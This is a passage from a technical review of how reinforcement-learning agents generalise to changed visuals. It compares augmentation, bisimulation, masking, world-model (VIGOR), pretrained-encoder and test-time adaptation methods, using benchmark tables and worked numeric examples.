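Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the loss equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The encoder could make the loss very small by producing the same numbers for every image, but the policy couldn't use those numbers to choose suitable actions, so the reinforcement learning updates discourage this.

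SODA trains the encoder to represent both images alike, whether or not the details they share matter for the task, while SVEA only requires both images to lead to the right value.

### Benchmark results from 2020 and 2021

Both papers used the DeepMind Control generalisation benchmark. The table averages the returns they report over the same five tasks. The maximum is 1,000.

| Method | Random colours | Video background |
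|---|---|---|
| RAD (crop) | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ (shift) | 603 | 578 |
| SODA, random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 |

Random convolution, which recolours the whole image, did very well with new colours but much less well with videos. Hansen and Wang suggest that it doesn't imitate new textures or local changes in colour. Overlay did well in both tests, although the blended photographs look little like the recoloured scenes, so an alteration can help without closely resembling the test.

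Much of the gain came from the overlay rather than from separating the two kinds of learning. SAC trained directly on overlaid images averaged 743 with video backgrounds, compared with 521 for RAD and 810 for SODA. The separation mattered much more for random convolution, where direct training averaged 277 and SODA averaged 583.

The video test is also fairly mild, since the video replaces only the sky. When the video replaced the whole background, RAD's score on a walking task fell from 606 to 56. SODA did substantially better than the other methods on this harder test, but still had room to improve on most tasks.

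In 2021, Hansen and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. The table shows success rates for two tasks.

| Method | Reach, training | Reach, test | Push, training | Push, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

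Adding random convolution to DrQ made it better at reaching in the test but worse in training, and left it barely able to push. SVEA avoided most of these losses, though it still failed more than half the pushing tests.

### Comparisons from 2026

SVEA is still useful, but it is no longer the strongest method. Park and colleagues compared it with newer methods under their seven types of visual distraction. On six control tasks, DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ, averaged 626, SVEA 726 and SRM 752. On four manipulation tasks, DrQ-v2 averaged 41, SVEA 83 and SRM 92. Park and colleagues' own method, which trains a world model to make consistent predictions, had the highest averages on both sets of tasks, 778 and 132.

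SVEA's average score on the manipulation tasks is twice DrQ-v2's, but much of that average comes from a minority of high scores. The average of the middle half of SVEA's results is only 39.

*KAGE-Bench* reports less favourable results for several methods, tested on the platform game's eight hardest visual changes. PPO agents trained with randomly coloured rectangles over parts of the image did better than ordinary PPO on seven of the eight, but their success still dropped substantially. (Cobbe and colleagues had found that a similar alteration helped in CoinRun.) DrQ, SVEA and PPO with random cropping and resizing all failed to learn the game.

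The researchers blame the alterations that move the image. A player has to judge the distance to a cliff from positions on the screen, and random shifts or crops disturb those positions. PPO failed with cropping but learned normally with coloured rectangles, which supports this explanation. The explanation is less certain for DrQ and SVEA, which use a different learning algorithm and ran through separate software.

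### Where varied training stops helping

Variety doesn't help with anything that stays the same throughout training. Even training on 100,000 CoinRun levels did little to teach agents to seek the coin, because it was always at the end of the level.

Varying appearances in training may not help if the variation is of the wrong kind. Changing the colours of a familiar wallpaper, for example, doesn't show the agent a new pattern. When Srivastava and colleagues varied the image colours while training PPO agents in houses, the agents coped better with a new goal object but not with new surfaces.

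Strong alterations can also remove information the agent needs. Suppose a jump in Frostbite is worth 10 points if the ice floe is white and 0 if it is blue, and random recolouring makes the two indistinguishable. The estimate with the smallest squared error is 5 for both. SVEA's clean images still show the difference, but its altered images pull both estimates towards 5. The recolouring isn't safe here because it changes the value of an action. In the Doom room, even a small shift could make a monster straight ahead look like one slightly to the left.

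In Hansen and Wang's version of the pushing task, a robot arm pushes a yellow cube to a red disc. SODA with random convolution did about as well in training as SAC with only random crops (14.4 against 14.5), but did worse when the colours changed (1.4 against 7.2). Lost colour information may explain the worse result, but this is uncertain because the cube and disc also differ in shape, and SVEA improved with random convolution on a similar task.

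Varied training can also make an agent much worse in the original scene while barely improving it in changed ones. Hansen and Wang trained SAC on the same random colours that they used in the test, which should be the ideal case for domain randomisation. In the pushing task, randomisation lowered the agent's return in the original scene from 14.5 to 9.3. It raised the return with random colours only from 7.2 to 7.8, a difference far smaller than the variation across the five runs. Randomisation makes the agent learn the task and the range of appearances at the same time, and if the agent doesn't learn to push the cube, it fails in every colour.

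## Learning representations that discard appearance

When training uses varied artwork, the network has to learn which visual differences it can ignore. Other methods train the encoder to discard those differences, using experience the agent collects in the training environment. These methods need a rule for deciding which images mean the same thing or which pixels matter. They also need training data in which the irrelevant details vary, which an agent that has seen only one set of textures may not have.

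### A distance that ignores the artwork

The bisimulation distance between two states is small if they give similar rewards and lead to similar futures. For an agent that follows a fixed policy, the distance between states x and y is

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ W(x′, y′).

Here r is the expected reward, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the probability distributions of the possible next states, x′ and y′. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each state has only one possible successor, W is d(x′, y′).

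The definition refers to itself, so one way to compute the distances is to set them all to zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Suppose the Doom monster stands two steps to the left, once in the Basic room and once in the Animated room, and the agent takes the same actions in both. The rewards are equal, so the first term is zero. The next states are another matching pair, with the monster one step to the left in each room, and their distance is still zero from the previous round, so the second term is zero too. The same happens in every later round, so two renderings of the same state have a distance of zero, however different they look.

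By comparison, a state with a monster straight ahead is far from a state with the monster one step to the left. In the first state, the agent earns 95 points and the episode ends. In the second, it loses 1 point and moves to the first state. With γ = 0.99, the distance between the two states is 96 + 0.99 × 95, or about 190.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, built an encoder around this idea. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains the encoder so that the distance between the codes of two pictures matches the bisimulation distance between their states. It draws a batch of stored steps, shuffles a copy of the batch to form random pairs, and adjusts the encoder to reduce

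J = (‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P_i, P_j))².

The codes of the two pictures are z_i and z_j, and ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. P_i and P_j are the probability distributions that a learned dynamics model predicts for the next codes. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for these distributions.

Suppose the agent has met the same state with two different floors, and both steps lose 1 point. If the two codes are 6 apart and the predicted next codes are 4 apart, the rewards are equal, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 and the loss is (6 − 3.96)², or about 4.2. The update moves the codes closer together. The next pair of codes is updated in the same way, so the targets keep shrinking towards zero.

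Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles and natural videos. SLAC, which learns by reconstructing images, generally did best on plain backgrounds, but its performance fell when the backgrounds moved. With video backgrounds, DBC did substantially better than all the other methods. In a simulated motorway drive past clouds, buildings and shadows, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images.

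In most of these tests, the agents trained with the same kind of distractor they later faced. In one exception, DBC trained with coloured circles and was then tested with videos without further training. The researchers report that the encoder had learned to ignore the background. But during training it had already seen similar robot poses with many different surroundings, so this doesn't test an agent that has seen only one background.

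### Rare rewards and a single background

DBC's loss gives the encoder little to learn from when rewards are rare. If only the last of 50 steps gives a reward, about 96 per cent of random pairs have equal rewards, so their only target is the predicted distance between the next codes. An encoder that gives every picture the same code is useless, but it has zero loss on all those pairs, and on every pair until the agent finds its first reward. DBC also trains the encoder through the agent's value estimates, which discourages this, but those estimates depend on the same rare rewards. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) measures similarity by what the agent can control instead of by reward, which should give the encoder something to learn from earlier.

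Training with a single background causes a different problem, because the bisimulation loss does not penalize codes that depend on a background that never changes. Suppose one number in the code z is kb, where b is the brightness of the wall and k is a learned weight. If the wall is the same in every training image, kb cancels out of z_i − z_j, so the loss is the same whether k is 0 or 100. If the wall is later repainted and b changes by 0.2, that number changes by 0.2k. When k is large, the policy may then receive an input far outside its training range.

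Zhang and colleagues point out that pixels can change without affecting the bisimulation distance, but the encoder learns to match that distance only on the images it is given. The Doom agent from the Basic room never saw the same state drawn in two ways, so training it with DBC would have provided no pair of images from which to learn that the floor doesn't matter.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

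Even with varied training, the distance defined above can be zero between states that require different actions, because their rewards are equal. For example, a monster may be two steps to the left in one state and two steps to the right in another. An agent that plays perfectly receives rewards of −1, −1 and 95 in both cases, so the distance is zero, although the agent has to move in opposite directions. The original bisimulation distance avoids this by comparing the two states under every action and taking the largest difference. DBC compares only the actions the agent took, because the maximum over actions is hard to compute from images.

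Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the difference in reward with a difference in behaviour:

d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ W(x′, y′).

Here π* is an optimal policy, and W now uses d* as the distance between states. When the actions are discrete, D is 0 if the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in both states and 1 if it never chooses the same action. For the monsters on the left and right, the best actions differ for two steps and then are both to shoot, so the distance is 1 + 0.99 × 1 + 0 = 1.99. The distance between two renderings of the same state is still zero.

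If an agent in a new room copies the best action from the training state closest to each state it meets, the distance also limits how far its policy can be from optimal. If the distance is zero, the copied policy is optimal. With γ = 0.99, the guarantee is informative only for close matches, with distances below about 0.5. An agent can't compute these distances in a redrawn room it hasn't yet solved, so it has to rely on an encoder that learned them elsewhere.

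Agarwal and colleagues train that encoder on successful episodes from two training environments. For each state in one episode, they find the nearest state in the other under d*. A contrastive loss then pulls the codes of these two states together and pushes the codes of other pairs apart. They call these codes policy similarity embeddings. The method needs several training environments and a nearly optimal policy in each, so, like DBC, it can't start from a single Doom room.

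The method was tested on a simple task in which a white block runs to the right and has to jump over a grey obstacle at exactly the right moment. The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can have 11 heights, making 286 tasks. Agents trained on 18 of them and were tested on the rest. In separate versions of the experiment, the 18 training tasks were spread widely over the possible settings, bunched in a narrow range, or chosen at random. The results are the percentages of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs.

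| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight penalties | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Policy similarity helped most when random convolution also altered the images. Adding a reward-based bisimulation loss made the same agents worse in all three cases. Without altered images, policy similarity had no effect on agents trained on a narrow range of tasks, so it seems to help more with tasks that fall between the training tasks than with tasks outside their range. These tasks differ in layout, however, so the result may not apply to new artwork. Agarwal and colleagues also report gains on the Distracting Control Suite, where the changes are visual.

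### Separating the properties of a scene

DARLA, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to learn a disentangled representation, in which each property of a scene has its own number. One number might encode the colour of the wall and another the position of an object, so a policy could use the position and ignore the colour.

The encoder learns first, from images alone, and stays fixed while the policy learns. It is part of a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images. In its basic form, the loss is

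reconstruction error + β × KL,

where KL measures how far the code strays from a set of independent random numbers. Setting β above 1 makes it costly to store information, which encourages the network to use separate numbers for properties that vary separately.

The training images therefore have to show those properties varying separately. If dark monsters always appear against pale walls, one number can describe both. If every wall is brick, nothing in training leads the network to reserve a number for wall texture, and a new texture may disturb the numbers that describe the monster. The policy needs variation too, because a policy trained with one wall colour can give the colour number any weight without affecting its reward, for the same reason that k could take any value in the DBC example. DARLA is therefore best suited to new combinations of properties that already varied during training.

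Park and colleagues describe a later method, ALDA, that also disentangles the code. It adds an associative memory, which maps unfamiliar codes back to ones like those from training. If the wall has its own number in the code, the memory could replace an unfamiliar value with a familiar one. The memory would help less if the new wall also changed the numbers for the monster.

### Keeping only the pixels that matter

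A method can also remove the background from the image instead of learning a representation that ignores it. The object masks described earlier did this using known object positions, but a network can also learn which regions to focus on. According to Park and colleagues, SGQN uses saliency maps to focus the encoder on regions that affect the choice of action, while SMG uses separate network branches to make the encoder extract information from the foreground.

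*Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lian and Yu, 2021) describes VAI, a method that learns its masks from 5,000 steps of random play, without labels or rewards. It works in three stages and assumes that the things that matter move against a fairly still background.

1. One network places keypoints on two frames of play. Another tries to reconstruct the second frame from features of the first, but may copy features from the second frame only around its keypoints. The keypoints have to sit on whatever moved, because the rest can come from the first frame.
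2. A decoder turns the features around the keypoints into a cleaner image of the foreground. VAI subtracts what the decoder produces from an empty input, which removes traces of the background that the decoder has memorised. A threshold then turns the result into a mask of zeros and ones.
3. VAI pastes the masked foreground onto artificial backgrounds with random colours, boxes, noise and darkened copies of the foreground itself. A third network, the adapter, learns to recover the clean foreground from these pictures.

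Only the adapter runs during play, and it removes the background from each frame before the policy receives it. Wang and colleagues considered giving the policy the keypoints directly, but a network can easily confuse a walking robot's left foot with its right. On the walking task in the original scene, an agent given keypoints scored 709, while one given VAI's masked images scored 889.

DrawerWorld, built to test VAI on realistic textures, is a simulation in which a robot arm opens or closes a drawer. Agents trained with a grid pattern on the table surface and were tested with either plain black or textures from photographs of real materials. The results table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for VAI and for SAC, the learning algorithm it builds on.

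| Table cover | Open: SAC | Open: VAI | Close: SAC | Close: VAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (training) | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Black | 95 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Blanket | 28 | 86 | 0 | 85 |
| Fabric | 2 | 99 | 0 | 74 |
| Metal | 35 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Marble | 3 | 43 | 0 | 49 |
| Wood | 18 | 94 | 0 | 70 |

VAI worked on most of the materials that made SAC fail, but it still failed about half the time on marble. Closing the drawer is the harder task because the gripper hides the handle.

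VAI could handle unseen materials because of both its masks and the many artificial backgrounds used to train its third network. When Wang and colleagues trained that network without the backgrounds, the drawer-opening agent succeeded only 18 per cent of the time on wood, 13 on metal and 38 on fabric, compared with 94, 98 and 99 per cent with them. A network that has learned to find the robot on one tablecloth may not find it on another, just as a segmenter may not recognise an enemy in a new texture.

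The mask also keeps the foreground's appearance, so repainting the robot arm or the drawer handle would still change the policy's input. VAI varies the foreground's colours slightly in training, but the DrawerWorld tests changed only the table cover.

The Doom room would also be awkward for VAI because the whole view, including the background, shifts when the player steps sideways, and the monster never moves within an episode. Wang and colleagues met a similar problem in a task with a stationary target. They solved it by taking half the frame pairs from different episodes, in which the target stood in different places. This might reveal the Doom monster too, but only in pairs where the player is standing in about the same spot.

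### Why world models remember the background

A world model predicts the results of the agent's actions. Some world models, including DreamerV3, learn partly by reconstructing the image from their internal representation of it, which pushes them to store anything that covers many pixels.

If a small ball covers 16 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, in front of a moving video, a reconstruction that leaves out the ball might be wrong by 0.8 at each of the ball's pixels. Those squared errors add up to 10.2. If the reconstruction instead draws the ball perfectly but is wrong by 0.1 at each of the other 4,080 pixels, the squared errors add up to 40.8. Making the background slightly sharper can therefore reduce the total error more than including the ball, even though the ball is the one object the player has to hit. This conflict hardly arises with a plain, still background, which fits SLAC's good results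 in Zhang and colleagues' original scenes and its worse results with distractors.

TD-MPC2 avoids reconstruction by predicting its own next code. In training, it reduces

‖F(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²,

where F is the dynamics model, z_t the code of the current picture and a_t the action. The code of the next picture, z_{t+1}, serves as a fixed target. Losses for predicting reward and value discourage the model from giving every picture the same code. Nothing in this objective requires the code to describe a video in the background, and unpredictable details make the next code harder to predict. A predictable distractor costs almost nothing to keep, however.

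Leaving out reconstruction also doesn't prepare the encoder for a background it has never seen. Park and colleagues trained models in clean scenes and tested them with visual changes. TD-MPC2, which doesn't reconstruct images, averaged 599 on control tasks and 40 on manipulation tasks, while DreamerV3, which does, averaged 635 and 64. Clean training scenes have no distractors to waste capacity on, so ignoring distractors gives no advantage there.

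### VIGOR

Park and colleagues argue that new visuals harm a world model in two ways. They distort the code of the current image, and the dynamics model then carries the error forward because it predicts each later code from the one before. If each prediction enlarged the error by half, an initial error of 0.1 would grow to about 0.34 after three steps. TD-MPC2 plans by comparing such sequences of predictions, so even a small initial error could lead it to choose a bad action.

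Their method, VIGOR, trains TD-MPC2 to make the same predictions from clean and altered pictures. An update works as follows:

1. Take a batch of short stretches of play and shift all the images by a few pixels. In half the stretches, also blend a random photograph into the first picture, using the overlay that SODA and SVEA use.
2. Encode the first picture of each stretch and predict the codes of the next three, using the actions the agent actually took.
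3. Bring each prediction closer to the code of the actual picture at that step, which has been shifted but has no photograph in it.
4. Encode pictures with and without a photograph, and bring the two codes into line.

Step 3 uses the loss

‖F(ẑ_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²,

where ẑ_t is the code of the first picture, possibly with a photograph, or the model's own prediction at later steps. This replaces TD-MPC2's usual prediction loss. Step 4 adds the same loss that SODA uses. The losses for reward and value stay as they were.

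Suppose an overlaid photograph makes a Doom monster look paler. Step 4 trains the encoder to give the altered image nearly the same code as the original. Step 3 trains the dynamics model to predict that moving left still brings the monster closer to the centre, even if the two codes differ slightly.

### How VIGOR compares

Park and colleagues compared VIGOR with eight other methods on six control tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, and four manipulation tasks: opening a door, fitting a nut, inserting a peg and lifting a cube. The seven types of distraction changed the colour of the agent's body or the background, put a video behind the agent, shifted the camera, or changed the light's position, colour or movement.

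The table gives average returns over ten runs, including those for DrQ-v2, SVEA and SRM already mentioned. The last column averages only the middle half of the manipulation results.

| Method | Control | Manipulation | Manipulation, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 | 16 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 | 39 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 | 51 |
| SimGRL | 710 | 40 | 7 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 | 2 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 | 30 |
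| HRSSM | 663 | 45 | 6 |
| Dr. G | 624 | 54 | 4 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 | 59 |

VIGOR is clearly an improvement, with the highest average on every task, but it still does poorly on some of them. In control, its average was only 3 per cent higher than SRM's, and the two were practically tied at swinging up a pole. In manipulation, its lead was 44 per cent, but this falls to 16 per cent when only the middle half of the results is counted. Inserting the peg accounts for 63 per cent of VIGOR's total manipulation score, while its average for fitting the nut was just 15.5.

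HRSSM replaces DreamerV3's image reconstruction with a bisimulation-based objective, yet it scored only slightly better than DreamerV3 in control and worse in manipulation. This is roughly what one would expect if bisimulation is weak when training shows a single background, because the bisimulation distance then has no second appearance to compare. However, HRSSM also differs from DreamerV3 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Park and colleagues note that most earlier world models designed to discard irrelevant detail need distractions in training or further adaptation during the test. Bisimulation is still in use. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for example, trains a bisimulation encoder for a world model that predicts codes instead of images.

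Dr. G is closer to VIGOR, since it also trains a world model on altered images to prepare for unfamiliar visuals. It makes two altered copies of every image and uses contrastive losses to match them, both in the encoder and in the model's predictions. It also learns to infer which action led from one state to the next. VIGOR directly reduces the difference between codes, without contrasting them with those of other images. VIGOR does better in the comparison, but part of its advantage may come from building on TD-MPC2, which learns these tasks faster than the older Dreamer model behind Dr. G.

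### Which parts of VIGOR matter

Park and colleagues removed or changed parts of VIGOR in two tasks from each group. The figures are percentages of the full method's score.

| Version | Control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only, no photographs | 83 | 47 |
| Photographs in every stretch | 62 | 79 |
| Without consistent predictions (step 3) | 89 | 46 |
| Without aligned codes (step 4) | 93 | 88 |
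| Without either | 76 | 33 |

In manipulation tasks, consistent predictions mattered much more than aligned codes, which supports the argument that errors grow as the model predicts further ahead. Adding photographs to every sequence of images made control much worse, so the model also needs to learn from some images without them.

Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR's robustness comes from this consistency and not from the choice of alteration. On three control tasks, the method still did well overall when they replaced the photographs with random convolution or with SRM's frequency masking. But a version that used only small shifts lost more than half its manipulation score, so VIGOR needs some strong alteration. The choice of alteration also determines much of what the model learns to ignore. With random convolution, VIGOR handled new colours well but did much worse with background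 videos. Park and colleagues say they chose photographs because they resemble the distractions an agent is likely to meet.

VIGOR also works with DreamerV3, a model that reconstructs images. It raised DreamerV3's average score from 635 to 768 in control and from 64 to 98 in manipulation, though the score for lifting a cube fell from 24 to 13. This version must reconstruct the image without the photograph even when its input contains one, so reconstruction no longer rewards the model for retaining the photograph and may even teach the model to remove it.

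None of the methods coped well when Park and colleagues rotated the camera. Rotation makes limbs look shorter, changes which objects overlap and sometimes leaves the agent out of view. Blending in a photograph doesn't reproduce these changes, and VIGOR's scores fell sharply along with the rest.

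## Pretrained vision and adaptation to the new appearance

The encoders in the previous section learned only from the training game, so nothing in their training taught them to ignore details that never changed there. Designers can avoid this limit by using an encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs. They can also give the agent images from the redrawn game and let it adapt.

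### What a frozen encoder does

A frozen encoder keeps its weights fixed while the agent learns to play. The encoder φ turns each image o into a list of numbers φ(o), and reinforcement learning trains only a policy that acts on those numbers. A policy that acts on object types transfers exactly if a repaint leaves the description of every state unchanged. With a frozen encoder, designers hope for an approximate version of the same condition:

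φ(f_c(s)) ≈ φ(f_c′(s)).

Suppose a network has learned to estimate distances from photographs of many rooms. The wallpaper varies, but the right answer for a wall two metres away is always two metres, so training penalises any estimate that depends on the wallpaper. The network may therefore produce similar outputs for a wall in the game before and after someone repaints it. The game's reward can't teach the network a shortcut either, because it never changes the network's weights.

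As with DARLA, if a number in the encoder's output φ(o) depends on a wall colour that never varied in training, the policy can still learn to rely on that colour. Freezing the encoder therefore helps only if repainting leaves most of the numbers in φ(o) nearly unchanged.

### Features from photographs in Doom

*Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) compared 24 frozen encoders in three simulators, including ViZDoom. Each encoder came from a network trained on images of real scenes to do one vision task, such as estimating distance, detecting edges or classifying objects. The researchers used a variant of PPO to train a small policy on each encoder's features.

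In Doom, agents with these pretrained features coped with new textures even when they had trained without varied textures. Agents trained from scratch under the same conditions did much worse. But when the training textures were many and resembled those in the test, the agents trained from scratch scored highest. Pretrained features can therefore partly replace varied training textures, but a fixed encoder may leave out details that a network trained on the game itself could use.

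The study found a similar advantage in scans of real buildings, where the agent knows the direction of its goal and has to find a way there. An agent gets full credit for reaching the goal only if it takes the shortest route. After training in just four buildings, agents with pretrained features scored 0.65 in new ones, while agents trained from scratch scored 0.46. Both had earned similar rewards in training. An agent that always received the same image did better than the one trained from scratch. The new buildings also had different layouts, so only the Doom test concerns textures alone.

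The best encoder depended on the task. Features for classifying objects worked best when the agent had to find a wooden crate, and features for estimating distance worked best when it had to explore. Neither did particularly well at the other task, and the encoders' rankings on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated (−0.09). Choosing a frozen encoder therefore also determines which information the policy can use, much as choosing a list of object types does.

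### PIE-G

Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, used a ResNet that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Their method, PIE-G, freezes this network and trains a policy on its features with DrQ-v2. It also alters the training images strongly, as SVEA does, which makes SVEA a fairer comparison than plain DrQ-v2. These are average returns on the DeepMind Control generalisation benchmark, calculated from the results for each task:

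| Test | DrQ-v2 | SVEA | PIE-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours (5 tasks) | 287 | 755 | 785 |
| Video behind the scene (6 tasks) | 329 | 748 | 744 |
| Video in place of the whole background (6 tasks) | 76 | 408 | 593 |

PIE-G has a large lead over SVEA only in the hardest test, where the video also replaces the ground. Yuan and colleagues report a 55 per cent gain there, which they get by averaging the percentage gains on the six tasks. PIE-G's average return across those tasks is 45 per cent higher than SVEA's.

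The features come from the second of the network's four main blocks. When colours were random, the walking agent scored 884 with these features and 306 with features from the last block. The second block still preserves the walker's outline, which the agent needs to control its limbs, while later blocks keep mostly abstract information about what a picture contains.

Freezing the encoder also helped. The walking agent's return in the hardest video test was 600 with a frozen encoder, but 455 when reinforcement learning could change it. ImageNet's category labels mattered less, as MoCo-v2, an encoder trained without labels, did about as well (585). An encoder trained on first-person videos of daily life scored only 441, perhaps because the benchmark shows the robot from the outside.

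PIE-G does update its batch normalisation statistics during the test. Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's mean and divides the result by the feature's standard deviation. For example, if a feature takes the values 2 and 4 in training, its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1, so the next layer receives −1 and 1. If a repaint raises both values by 5, the training statistics would turn them into 4 and 6, while statistics from the new images would restore −1 and 1. Yuan and colleagues found that updating the statistics this way improved performance in the most difficult tests. The update trains no weights, but it does use images from the changed scene.

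PIE-G still has trouble with some changes in appearance. On a task in which a robot arm reaches for a brick, its return fell from 199 to 122 when the arm changed colour, to 96 when the platform did, and to 44 when both did. DrQ-v2's return fell from 204 to less than 1 with both changes. In DrawerWorld, PIE-G closed the drawer 59 per cent of the time on wood, 95 on metal and 71 on a blanket. VAI, the masking method from the previous section, did better on all three without pretraining on photographs, although the two methods' results come from separate experiments.

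### When pretrained features stop helping

Newer pretrained encoders don't always help. When Srivastava and colleagues changed the surfaces in their simulated houses, frozen DINOv2 features helped PPO, but agents with I-JEPA or MAE features did worse than PPO trained from scratch.

MAE may have done worse than ordinary PPO partly because it learns by predicting the pixels in hidden parts of photographs, which could encourage it to keep details of texture. But I-JEPA doesn't predict pixels, and it also did worse than PPO. The encoders differ in both their training images and their objectives, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

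Results from earlier studies of agents that learn a world model also conflict. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Schneider and colleagues found that frozen features do not necessarily help with unfamiliar visuals, while Jones and colleagues found benefits when the visual change was severe. One possible but untested explanation is that the visual details in Schneider and colleagues' experiments also varied during training, so an encoder trained from scratch could learn to ignore them. This would fit the Doom result, where training from scratch worked better once the textures were varied enough.

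### What adaptation requires

Three other methods use data from the new appearance, but they need different amounts of it.

| Method | Data from the new appearance | Rewards there | What it adds or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image translation | Images from play, with no matching old images | Yes, to choose the translator | A translator in front of the agent |
| Self-supervised updates | Images and actions from the current episode | No | The encoder |
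| Latent alignment | Matching pairs of images, and an agent already trained on the new look | Yes, to train that agent | A simple map between encoder and policy |

None of these methods is evaluated strictly zero-shot, since each fits something to the new appearance. The papers on translation and alignment still use the term "zero-shot" because the original policy gets no further training.

### Translating new images into the old style

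*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (Gamrian and Goldberg, 2018) leaves the agent unchanged and uses a translator to redraw each new image in the old style. The agent then responds as it would in the original game. ASPECT also redraws what the agent sees, but it uses a language model to choose what each object should become, whereas this translator learns the correspondence from two collections of images.

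The researchers collected the images by running an untrained agent in both versions of the game. They then trained two generators, G_old, which turns new images into old ones, and G_new, which does the reverse. For each generator, another network, the discriminator, learns to tell its output from real images, and the generator learns to fool it. Training also requires that an image survive the round trip, so that for a new image x and an old image y,

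G_new(G_old(x)) = x and G_old(G_new(y)) = y.

These conditions don't guarantee a correct translation. In Breakout, one generator could flip every image left to right while restyling it, and the other could flip it back. Both conditions would hold and the flipped images could look real, but the agent would move its paddle the wrong way. Gamrian and Goldberg tested each translator by letting the agent play with it, and used the agent's score to decide which translator to keep and when to stop training. This requires rewards from the new game and may make the reported scores somewhat optimistic.

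The method was tested on four versions of Breakout with added shapes or lines. The agent had scored 302 in the original game after 43 million frames of training.

| Addition to the picture | Agent alone | Agent with translator |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves from time to time | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

Translation restored the agent's skill in all four versions. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues reinforcement learning from the old weights, did not. Even in the best cases, fine-tuning took as long as training a new agent from scratch.

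The translators made visible mistakes, including missing or smudged bricks and sometimes a missing ball. A generator has to redraw the whole picture, with no constraint to preserve the game's objects. The agent could evidently tolerate these errors in Breakout, but it would have little chance of playing well if it only ever saw the ball briefly.

Translation was harder in Road Fighter, a driving game whose later levels also differ in features such as road width. The translated agent played adequately but not optimally, so Gamrian and Goldberg used its games as demonstrations for a new agent, which improved on them with further reinforcement learning.

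### Updating the encoder during play

The agent can also learn from the new images while it plays, without any reward. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, call their method PAD. It gives the encoder a second task whose correct answer is always available. For robot control, a small extra network has to work out from two successive images which action the agent took between them. Its loss is

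L = ‖a_t − h(z_t, z_{t+1})‖²,

where a_t is the action, z_t and z_{t+1} are the encoder's outputs for the two images, and h is the extra network.

During training, the encoder learns from both this loss and the reward. After the appearance changes, the agent keeps playing and updates the encoder and h once per time step, using only L. The part that chooses actions from the encoder's output stays fixed.

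When an agent steps left in a repainted room, everything in view shifts to the right. The encoder may not capture this shift under the new textures, in which case h predicts the wrong action. The update then changes the encoder so that its output reflects the movement again. Giving every image the same code would not solve this task, because h could not then be used to infer which action the agent took.

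Hansen and colleagues tested PAD on nine simulated control tasks with random colours. SAC averaged 467, and SAC trained on 100 random colour schemes averaged 464. An agent trained with the extra task averaged 489 when its encoder stayed fixed during the test and 532 when the encoder kept learning. Updating the encoder helped on every task, but the average gain was only about 9 per cent.

On the walking task, updating raised the return by 15 per cent in ordinary episodes and by 44 per cent in episodes ten times as long. On a balancing task, however, the longer episodes showed no improvement.

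PAD also improved results under every change of texture and lighting tested in a ViZDoom maze. The extra task there was to recognise whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, because identifying which of a few discrete actions the agent took is too easy to teach the encoder much. The method worked on a real robot too, including under continuously changing disco lights.

The extra task doesn't necessarily teach the encoder to detect what matters for the reward. In the simple Doom room, the moving walls are enough to show that the agent stepped left, so if only the monster's appearance changes, the encoder can solve the extra task without learning to recognise the monster. An agent that stands still, as the one from the Flat room did, would also produce almost identical images and learn very little from them. L also doesn't require the encoder to return to the codes that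 the fixed part of the policy was trained on. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the codes don't drift far because the encoder was already trained on the same task alongside the game.

### Connecting one agent's encoder to another's policy

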